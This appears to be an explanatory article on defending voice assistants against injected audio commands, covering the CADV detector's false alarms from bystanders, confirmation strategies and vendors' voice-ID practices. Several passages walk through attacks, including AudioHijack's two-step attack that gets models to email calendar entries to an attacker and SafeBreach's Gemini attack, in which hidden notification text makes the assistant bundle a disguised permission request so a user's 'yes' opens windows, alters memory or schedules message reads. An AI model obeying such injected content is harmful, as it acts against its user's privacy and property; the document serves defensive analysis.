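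A designer can combine CADV with a defensive prompt, which could stop some of the commands that CADV misses. The benefit depends on whether the two defences fail on the same attacks. If the prompt stopped a third of all attacks, independently of CADV, the average attack success rate would fall from 13.9% to about 9.3%. If it stopped only attacks that CADV already blocks, the rate would stay at 13.9%. Liu and colleagues did not report a test of the combination.

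## Why do false positives rise when many people talk?

A bystander's voice can be loud, sound unlike the user, and contain meaningful words, which are all the features CADV looks for in an attack. All three of CADV's checks then flag the input for the same reason, so requiring them to agree gives little protection against false positives. In a test with a meeting in the background, CADV flagged 35% of harmless requests.

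### Six places, 200 requests each

For this test, Liu and colleagues mixed harmless instructions with recordings from DEMAND, a public collection of background noise. They tested 200 mixtures for each of six scenes. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from their counts.

| Background | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
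| Subway station | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| Street traffic | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0% to 3% |
| Bus | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0% to 4% |
| Park | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4% |
| Cafeteria | 28 of 200 | 14% | 10% to 20% |
| Meeting | 70 of 200 | 35% | 29% to 42% |

The rates for the station, street, bus and park are too close to tell apart. The rates for the cafeteria and the meeting clearly differ from those four and from each other.

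False positives seem to depend on whether a few voices are close enough to understand, since the number of people nearby can't explain these results on its own. CADV flagged none of the requests in the station scene, which *DEMAND* (Thiemann, Ito and Vincent, 2013) describes as the main transfer area of a busy subway station. A busy office cafeteria probably holds more people than a meeting room, but it caused fewer than half as many false positives. In a station, distant voices blur together, and a speech recogniser may find no words in them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Liu and colleagues don't report which checks flagged each input.

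### Three correct answers, one wrong conclusion

Suppose a user asks a phone for the weather while a colleague across the table says that the review has moved to Thursday. The separator puts the colleague's voice on the second track. The colleague is sitting nearby, so the track is loud enough for the energy gate to flag it. The speaker check correctly detects that the two voices differ, and the transcript filter correctly detects meaningful words.

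The checks analyze the sound correctly, but CADV treats a loud, different voice saying meaningful words as an attack, and ordinary conversation also fits that description. CADV handles laughter and speech that leaks from the user's track better, because at least one check can identify them as harmless.

A better separator might make the problem worse, because a cleaner second track would give the speaker check a more distinct voice and let the recogniser transcribe more words. Poor separation doesn't reliably help either. A track that mixes two bystanders is still loud and unlike the user's voice, and even a jumbled transcript can contain enough meaningful words.

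The transcript filter also requires a minimum length, so it should ignore some brief remarks. *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR* (2025) analyses ten hours of television debates in which people talked over each other almost 16% of the time. The 49% of overlaps that lasted longer than a second accounted for about 84% of the overlapping time. A minimum length could therefore exclude many short interruptions but little of the sustained talk. Raising the minimum would let more short commands through.

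### When one cause triggers every check

An example with invented numbers shows how much protection is lost when a bystander triggers all three checks. Suppose that somebody else is talking in 13% of harmless inputs, and that each check flags 70% of those inputs and 1% of the others. The false positive rate of one check is then:

0.13 × 0.70 + 0.87 × 0.01 = 0.0997, or about 10%

If their mistakes were independent, all three checks would flag only 0.1% of harmless inputs. But a bystander raises all three rates together, so the calculation has to treat inputs with and without a bystander separately:

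0.13 × 0.70³ + 0.87 × 0.01³ = 0.0446, or about 4.5%

This is 45 times the rate expected under independence, and almost all the false alarms come from the 13% of inputs with a bystander. The next table shows the same calculation for quieter and busier places.

| Inputs with a bystander | One check alone | All three, assuming independence | All three, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
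| 13% | 10% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| 100% | 70% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

When every input includes a bystander, assuming the checks are independent gives the right answer again, because the inputs no longer differ in whether one is present. The false positive rate is still high because each check flags 70% of these inputs. It is close to the 35% from the meeting test, but many other combinations of numbers would give the same result.

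The example also shows that an extra check would help much more if it could tell a harmless bystander from an attacker than if it only detected that somebody else was talking. A fourth check that also flagged 70% of bystanders would reduce the 34.3% to 24%, while one that flagged only 5% would reduce it to 1.7%.

### Does each extra person add to the risk?

The simplest model of a growing crowd gives every bystander the same chance of causing a false alarm:

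P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each bystander independently had a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm during a request (an invented figure), the chance of a false alarm would be 10% with one bystander, 27% with three and 57% with eight. Each additional bystander raises the chance by less, because some of the requests they affect would have triggered an alarm anyway.

People don't talk independently of each other, although the formula assumes they do. In *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025), Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues used recordings of up to eight people holding as many as four conversations in one room. Their software relies on the observation that people usually take turns within a conversation but often talk at the same time as people in other conversations.

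Six people sharing one conversation may therefore produce no more speech than two. If somebody is talking 60% of the time, two people would each talk 30% of the time and six would each talk 10%. With a fixed 30% for each person, the formula gives 51% for two people, which is too low, and 88% for six, which is far too high. The number of separate conversations is probably a better guide to the amount of speech than the number of people.

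The value of q can also change as a room fills. A single clear voice is easy to transcribe, but the same voice may be unintelligible among twenty others. This might be why the station caused no false alarms. Bystanders also differ in how much they talk, since one may be on the phone for an hour while another says nothing.

### How often people talk at once

Overlap is the share of time when at least two people are speaking. *Joint speech and overlap detection* (2023) reports overlap of 24.7% for AMI (a collection of research meetings with up to five people), 22.9% for dinner parties and 3.2% for a large set of broadcasts.

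These overlap figures depend on how annotators mark the speech, so comparisons are safest within one study. *Recognizing Overlapped Speech in Meetings* (2018) reports 14.7% overlap in six work meetings and gives this as twice AMI's rate, which would put AMI at about 7%.

In *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 714 smart-glasses recordings of Mandarin conversation. In the meetings, average overlap rose from 3.9% with three people to 28.1% with eight, though not steadily, and it varied more in larger groups. Most meetings had only three or four people. Two-person conversations averaged 7.5% overlap, more than the three-person meetings, so the type of conversation matters as well as the number of people.

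Meetings in the ICSI collection averaged six people but had much less overlap than AMI's, most of which had four, according to *Listening to Multi-talker Conversations* (2024). *Scaling Multi-Talker ASR with Speaker-Agnostic Activity Streams* (2025) reports that two people spoke at once 21.0% of the time in AMI's test recordings and 13.6% of the time in ICSI's, while three or more did so 6.0% of the time in AMI's and 1.4% in ICSI's. Most overlaps in these meetings therefore involved only two voices, which suits a separator with two output tracks.

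Overlap rates probably understate the problem for an assistant, because they describe single moments and a request lasts several seconds. One remark during that time is enough to put a second voice in the recording. People in a meeting also tend to stop talking when a colleague starts speaking to them, but they may carry on if the colleague is speaking to a phone.

### Separation and labelling in larger groups

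More voices also make it harder to work out who said what. On clean artificial mixtures, adding a third voice lowers the quality of MossFormer2's separated tracks by about 5 dB. The closest evidence for real conversations comes from Gao and colleagues' competition, in which teams built software to transcribe speech and label who said it.

| System | Error rate, two people | Error rate, three to eight people |
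|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 5.23% | 27.95% |
| Runner-up in meetings | 6.57% | 48.92% |
| Organisers' baseline | 18.67% | 57.81% |

The length of the meetings also contributed to the increase. They lasted about 19 minutes on average, compared with about five for the two-person conversations, so the software had to keep track of each voice for longer. Gao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of overlapping speech, length and frequent changes of speaker, but did not report error rates for each group size.

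One study did compare recordings with different numbers of speakers, although its task was to predict turn-taking. *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026) found no significant link between the number of speakers and the system's performance (correlation 0.069). Performance was modestly worse when more of the speech overlapped. This again suggests that a designer should measure overlapping speech rather than the number of speakers.

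Overlapping speech also makes transcripts unreliable. In Nguyen and colleagues' crowded rooms, audio-only baseline systems had word error rates above 100%, which is possible because a recogniser can add words nobody said. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports a word error rate of 53% on the overlapping parts of AMI meetings, where the recogniser tended to omit words rather than substitute wrong ones. CADV should do better because it separates the voices before transcribing them, but both added and missing words could still affect its transcript filter. Added words could make a harmless murmur look like speech, and missing words could cause the filter to clear a bystander or miss a command.

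A designer might want CADV to apply a different rule when it detects a crowd. The same study of a Greek-English recogniser tested software that counted the speakers perfectly but was poor at finding when their speech overlapped. At best, only 30% to 39% of what it marked as overlap was correct. Counting voices may therefore be practical. But if CADV were more lenient when it detected a crowd, an attacker could play recorded chatter before giving the command.

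### What the meeting test leaves out

Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of speakers, so their test doesn't measure how quickly false positives rise with each additional person. They describe the meeting scene as several people talking at once in a small room. In their documentation, Thiemann and colleagues say only that people in a meeting room were discussing the microphone array, not how many people there were.

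CADV's test used six of DEMAND's 18 scenes. The other 12 include a living room, a kitchen and a university restaurant at lunchtime. The living room and kitchen would have been especially useful, because people often keep smart speakers there.

Each scene is also a single five-minute recording. If a request lasts five seconds, the recording has only 60 stretches that don't overlap, so many of the 200 mixtures probably share some background speech. The collection has 16 channels for each scene, but the microphones were at most 22 cm apart and recorded the same people. The confidence intervals describe chance variation within one meeting, and another meeting could easily have a false positive rate outside the range of 29% to 42%.

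Liu and colleagues also don't say how loud they made the background compared with the user, although Thiemann and colleagues had preserved the real differences in noise level between places. A quieter mixture would leave more of the bystanders' speech below the energy gate. Language might matter too, because Thiemann and colleagues recorded in and around Rennes, where many of the bystanders were presumably speaking French. A recogniser set to another language might find fewer meaningful words.

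The test covered only harmless requests. Attack detection rates measured in a crowded room would need careful interpretation, because CADV might block an attack only because a colleague was talking. In the meeting scene, CADV could block about 35% of attacks for this reason, even if its checks detected none of them.

### Ignoring the bystander

Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious command. A designer can also try to avoid the false alarm by enrolling the user's voice. The assistant could then act only on the user's track, without having to decide whether a second voice was an attack.

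With enrolment, the assistant has to find the user's voice in the mixture and recover enough of it to understand the request. Horiguchi and colleagues' tests with overlapping speech and the competition on real conversations show that both tasks are difficult. Enrolment could therefore replace many of CADV's false alarms with rejected or misunderstood requests. Liu and colleagues did not test CADV with enrolled users, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

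### Using direction and lip movements

People around a table speak from different directions, so a device with several microphones can use direction to isolate the user without enrolment. But extra microphones don't guarantee a better result. The glasses in Gao and colleagues' competition had four microphones. Some teams kept only one channel, some averaged all four, and others tried separating voices by direction. One team tested two multichannel separation methods but averaged the channels in its final system, which came second on two-person conversations. These were competitors' choices, not controlled experiments, so they don't show that direction is useless.

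Direction would probably help most on a device that stays in a fixed position relative to the user. The wearer's mouth is always in the same place below a pair of glasses, whereas a phone on a meeting table has to locate its user.

Video can help too. On Nguyen and colleagues' recordings, software that combined sound with lip movements had a word error rate of 49.9%, about half that of the systems without video. *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (Klement, Polok and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced the rate to 33.7% by using video of the target speaker to pick out that person's words.

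A third of the words were still wrong, and many smart speakers have no camera. Short requests may also be difficult. When Klement, Polok and colleagues divided the recordings into automatically detected stretches of speech, many under five seconds long, the error rate doubled to 68%. They attribute this to training on segments of about 50 seconds, so training on shorter ones might fix it.

### Finding out whom the bystander is talking to

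Enrolment, direction and video help an assistant follow its user. Addressee detection could distinguish a colleague talking to a friend from an attacker talking to the assistant, which CADV's current checks can't do.

*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight speech systems in conversations between three or four people and an assistant called Aria. The systems listened to continuous audio and had to decide when to speak. The best, MiniCPM-o 4.5, spoke after 95.5% of the requests that named Aria, but also after 186 of the 4,704 requests (4.0%) meant for other people or devices.

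Suppose CADV added a fourth check that performed this well on the second track, and its errors were independent of the other checks' errors. The false positive rate in the meeting would then fall from 35% to about 1.4%, and CADV would miss only 4.5% of the attacks it now catches.

Results would almost certainly be worse in real rooms, because Ma and colleagues used synthetic voices that never overlapped. Performance also varied widely between systems. PersonaPlex stayed silent in only about 4% of the periods when it should have. In studies of real group conversations, language models did little better at identifying the addressee than a program that always gave the most common answer.

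An attacker could also adapt to the check by leaving out the assistant's name. In a comparison test, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with labelled speakers, and it responded to 94.7% of requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that relied on context. If a model that behaved this way served as CADV's fourth check, it could misclassify an injected command as ordinary conversation and let it through. MiniCPM-o responded almost equally often with and without the name, so not every model has this weakness.

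*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of risks to audio agents, adds that detecting speech meant for a device doesn't establish who is speaking or whether that person is allowed to request the action. A guest who says "unlock the door" is addressing the assistant. CADV might be right to block the guest while the owner is talking, but the addressee check alone couldn't justify that decision.

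Another possibility is to work out which conversation a bystander belongs to. Nguyen and colleagues' baseline does this from timing, with a score for each pair of people:

score = 1 − (time both are talking / time either is talking)

If two people each talk for 40 seconds and overlap for 4, someone is talking for a total of 76 seconds. The score is 1 − 4/76, or 0.95, which suggests they are taking turns in one conversation. If they instead overlap for 30 seconds, the score is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4, which suggests two conversations.

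Timing alone wouldn't distinguish an attacker who talks over the user from someone in another conversation. The topics people discuss could help more. Klement, Polok and colleagues used a language model to compare topics, which raised the score for grouping speakers correctly by conversation from 0.82 to 0.97 out of 1. When they added artificial errors to the transcripts, the score stayed above 0.90 with up to about 30% of the words wrong.

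A defence could use the same method to treat a colleague's "send me the link" as harmless when it continues a discussion about a document, and to flag a command unrelated to any conversation. Neither group tested the method for this purpose, and their recordings lasted about six minutes, much longer than a request. To collect that much context, the assistant would have to keep transcribing everyone in the room, including people who never agreed to it.

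## What should happen after an alarm?

An assistant's response to an alarm should depend on how much damage the command could do. It can usually carry out a flagged request to turn on a light, but it should hold a flagged payment until the user approves it on a screen. Spoken approval is less secure, because an attacker may inject the "yes" or use the user's own "yes" to answer a question the user never heard.

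### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to drop the whole input. This blocks the attack but also loses the user's request. Anyone who can set off the alarm can then stop the assistant from working, even with a sound that the model would never have acted on. Asking the user to try again helps if the other voice belonged to a passer-by, but it helps less in a meeting, where the same colleagues will probably still be talking.

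The assistant could instead pass on only the track it judges to be the user's. If the separation works, the user gets an answer without interruption, whether or not the other voice belonged to an attacker. If it fails, the injected command may stay in the user's track, or the assistant may pick the attacker's track, and the user gets no warning. Liu and colleagues describe both responses for CADV. Their decision rule blocks the input, but they also want the defence to isolate the suspicious speech and preserve the user's.

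Asking for confirmation lets the user decide whether the command should run. If the alarm was false, a question such as "Did you ask me to send Anna $50?" takes only a few seconds to answer. Liu and colleagues recommend confirmation for crowded places but warn against treating the inconvenience as negligible. At the 35% false positive rate in their meeting test, someone who gave 30 harmless commands would have to answer about ten questions. After that many false alarms, people might well say yes without listening.

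An assistant can ask fewer questions if it carries out harmless commands and holds only the risky ones. If a fifth of those 30 commands were risky, and false alarms were equally common for risky and harmless commands, the user would get about two questions.

It isn't always obvious which actions are risky. Chen and colleagues gave the models in their AudioHijack tests common tools for searching the web, downloading files, listing calendar entries and sending email. Listing the calendar is harmless if only the user sees the result, but their two-step attack emailed the entries to an attacker. Even a web search can reveal something private. The assistant's checks therefore have to cover where information goes as well as which tool it uses.

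The software that carries out tool calls would enforce the limits, and the model should not decide which actions to hold, because a hijacked model could label a payment as harmless. Cardinale (2026), in the abstract of a talk on securing voice agents, recommends assuming that an attacker will eventually control the model and making sure that nothing irreversible happens when one does.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

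The assistant should ask when the expected loss from an attack exceeds the cost of interrupting the user:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the command is an attack, L is the loss if it succeeds, and c is the loss from the interruption.

Suppose an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, as in the earlier example with one attack per 10,000 commands. Suppose also that a question costs the user $0.10 in time and annoyance, that wrongly switching a light does $0.50 of harm, and that the money transfer is for $500.

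| Command | Probability of attack | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a light | 8% | $0.50 | $0.04 | $0.10 | Don't ask |
| Transfer money | 8% | $500 | $40 | $0.10 | Ask |

A question is worthwhile when the probability is above c/L, which is 20% for the light and 0.02%, or one in 5,000, for the transfer.

These amounts are invented, and a designer would struggle to estimate p because nobody knows how common attacks are. A rough estimate is enough for the transfer, since the question would still be worth asking if p were almost 400 times smaller. The example also simplifies by using the same p for both commands. A flagged transfer is probably more likely to be an attack than a flagged light command, because attackers have more to gain from it.

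The assistant should confirm a large enough transfer even when no detector has raised an alarm. In the earlier example, the detectors missed about 14 attacks per million commands, so roughly one unflagged command in 70,000 was an attack. If each question costs $0.10, the assistant should confirm any transfer above about $7,000.

The rule assumes that asking always stops the attack. If it stops only a share s of attacks, the benefit of asking is s × p × L. A question that stopped half of all attacks would save an average of $20 on each flagged $500 transfer and leave another $20 at risk. The confirmation method therefore matters as much as the decision to ask.

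### The trouble with a spoken "yes"

AudioHijack's two-step attack provides some evidence that asking the user for confirmation helps. The attack succeeded in 59% of attempts against Voxtral-Mini, which often asked before sending the email, compared with 83% against Phi-4-Multimodal and 95% against Ultravox-v5. Attacks that needed only one tool succeeded against Voxtral-Mini 89% to 96% of the time, so it was not especially resistant otherwise.

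A breakdown of the results supports this explanation. Voxtral-Mini made the necessary tool calls in 63% of attempts, compared with 90% for Phi-4-Multimodal, but almost all the calls it made were correct. If it had made them in 90% of attempts, the attack would have succeeded in about 84%, nearly the same as against Phi-4-Multimodal.

However, the experiment wasn't designed to test confirmation. An attack apparently counted as a failure if the model stopped to ask, although a real user might have said yes. The model also wasn't required to ask, and the attack still worked more often than not. Software between the model and its tools could require confirmation every time.

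An attacker who can inject a command can also try to inject the answer to the assistant's question. SafeBreach, a security company, reports in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that Google's Gemini opens the microphone automatically after asking a question. This gives an attacker a predictable moment to play a "yes". The word lasts about half a second, too short for a reliable voice check.

Even a genuine "yes" from the user may authorise the wrong action, as SafeBreach demonstrated with Gemini. The hidden content in this attack arrived as text notifications from messaging apps, not as injected audio, and Gemini processed the notifications when the user asked about new messages.

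Google had already blocked a simpler version of the attack. When SafeBreach's researcher planted an instruction to open a window the next time the user said yes, Gemini refused every time. But it opened the window if its last message was a request for permission and the user agreed. The researcher inferred that Google's software checked whether the user's answer made sense as a reply to Gemini's last message.

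The new attack made Gemini ask two questions in one reply. One was a request for permission to carry out the attacker's action, in a form the user could not hear or understand, and the other was harmless and clear. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, Google's check apparently accepted the answer as permission for the attacker's action.

In demonstrations, the attack opened smart windows, saved a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach's earlier attack had failed to change the memory or schedule tasks, perhaps because Google protected those features more strictly. That protection failed once the user appeared to have agreed. SafeBreach describes individual demonstrations and gives no success rates, so its report doesn't establish how reliable the attack was.

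SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which screens for malicious text, had mitigated the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fix runs on Google's servers and that users can control only whether Gemini can read their notifications.

An injected sound that influenced the assistant's reply could misdirect a "yes" in the same way, although SafeBreach tested only text. A designer can make this harder by having software outside the model write the confirmation question from the pending tool call. The assistant should play that question with no other speech, so the user hears one request and the answer can apply only to it.

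The assistant could also ask the user to repeat the amount and the recipient, which would give the voice check more speech to compare. Including a random word would defeat a recording made in advance, but not an attacker who could hear the question and synthesise a reply in time.

### Confirming on a screen

Injected audio can't tap a button, so approval on a screen is much harder to fake. The screen should show the exact action, including any amount and recipient, and the assistant should not accept a spoken answer instead of a tap. A smart speaker without a screen could send the request to the user's phone, where a fingerprint or face check would also help confirm who approved it.

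Showing the question without requiring a tap is not enough. In one of SafeBreach's demonstrations, the hidden question was visible on the phone, but the attack relied on the user listening to Gemini without looking at the screen. SafeBreach notes that people are most likely to have their notifications read aloud when they aren't holding the phone, such as while driving.

A screen is also most inconvenient for these people. A driver should not have to read a payment request in traffic, and a cook may have wet hands. Some people use a voice assistant because they can't see or operate a touchscreen, so they would need another method, such as a physical switch. The assistant could hold a non-urgent action until the user is free to look, but this won't work for a message that must go out immediately.

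To extend the earlier example, suppose a spoken question costs $0.10 and stops half of all attacks, while approval on a screen costs $1 and stops 98%. Suppose also dropping a genuine command costs the user $0.20 for the light and $5 for the transfer. The table gives the average total cost of each response when an alarm has an 8% chance of being real.

| Response | Light switch | $500 transfer |
|---|---|---|
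| Act without asking | $0.04 | $40.00 |
| Ask aloud | $0.12 | $20.10 |
| Ask on a screen | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| Drop the command | $0.18 | $4.60 |

For example, asking on a screen before the transfer costs $1 plus 2% of the $40 expected loss, or $1.80. The best responses are to switch the light without asking and to confirm the transfer on a screen. But if looking at a screen costs a driver $5 instead of $1, the total rises to $5.80, and dropping the transfer command becomes better. An assistant that knows its user is driving might therefore cancel a flagged transfer and explain why.

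### What products do now

Amazon presents voice recognition mainly as a way to personalise Alexa, but also uses it to control purchases. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal calendars, messages, reminders and music among its uses, along with an option to accept orders only from recognised household members. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* claims that voice ID "ensures" that only those people place orders.

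That claim is too strong for a technology that makes mistakes even on clean recordings. The restriction also excludes digital purchases, such as Kindle books and Prime videos, and payments through Amazon Pay.

Amazon also lets users disable voice purchasing (*Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*) or require a four-digit spoken code (*Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*). An attacker would have a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a random code, but anyone nearby could overhear the user saying it.

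The code may also offer limited protection. According to an iDownloadBlog how-to article, Alexa can stop asking for the code once it recognises the voice of someone who has already given it, and this setting is on by default. The setting may have changed since, but while it is on, a good imitation of the user's voice could get past both checks.

Google is more cautious about its equivalent, Voice Match. It currently describes Voice Match as a way to tell people apart, personalise responses, let people start a conversation hands-free and recognise the user better in noisy places. None of these is a promise to keep an attacker out. Google came closer to one on an older help page, which described Voice Match as a way to "verify who you are" before the assistant gave personal results.

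Google has also warned users, as quoted by GearBrain, that a similar-sounding voice might pass this check and get access to personal results, including the ability to send email or make a payment.

Google treats entertainment differently from personal information on shared speakers. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, guests can play music through the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. Turning off Voice Match also turns off personal results, but users can turn personal results back on while Voice Match stays off. This resembles allowing harmless actions and restricting risky ones, except that users can remove the restriction.

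Apple describes Siri's voice comparison as protection against accidents, and OpenAI describes GPT-Live's focus on the user's voice as help with background sound. Neither company claims in these descriptions that its feature protects against a deliberate attacker.

Some products also check the action itself. SafeBreach found that Gemini compared web links with Google's list of unsafe sites and refused to open untrusted ones. But a link that passed the check could redirect the phone into a Zoom meeting and stream the user's video without the user's confirmation. A check like this needs to cover the action a link finally triggers as well as the link itself.

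Chen and colleagues reported AudioHijack to Microsoft and Mistral AI, whose commercial voice agents they had attacked. Mistral did not respond to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment, according to Futurism. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said they had tested the model directly under controlled conditions. It said that in practice developers often build models into applications, and that it gives them tools and guidance for adding further protection.

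Microsoft's description of the study is fair, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models and simple voice agents, not complete products or devices. But Microsoft's response leaves much of the protection to application developers, and users cannot easily tell whether a developer has added a confirmation step.
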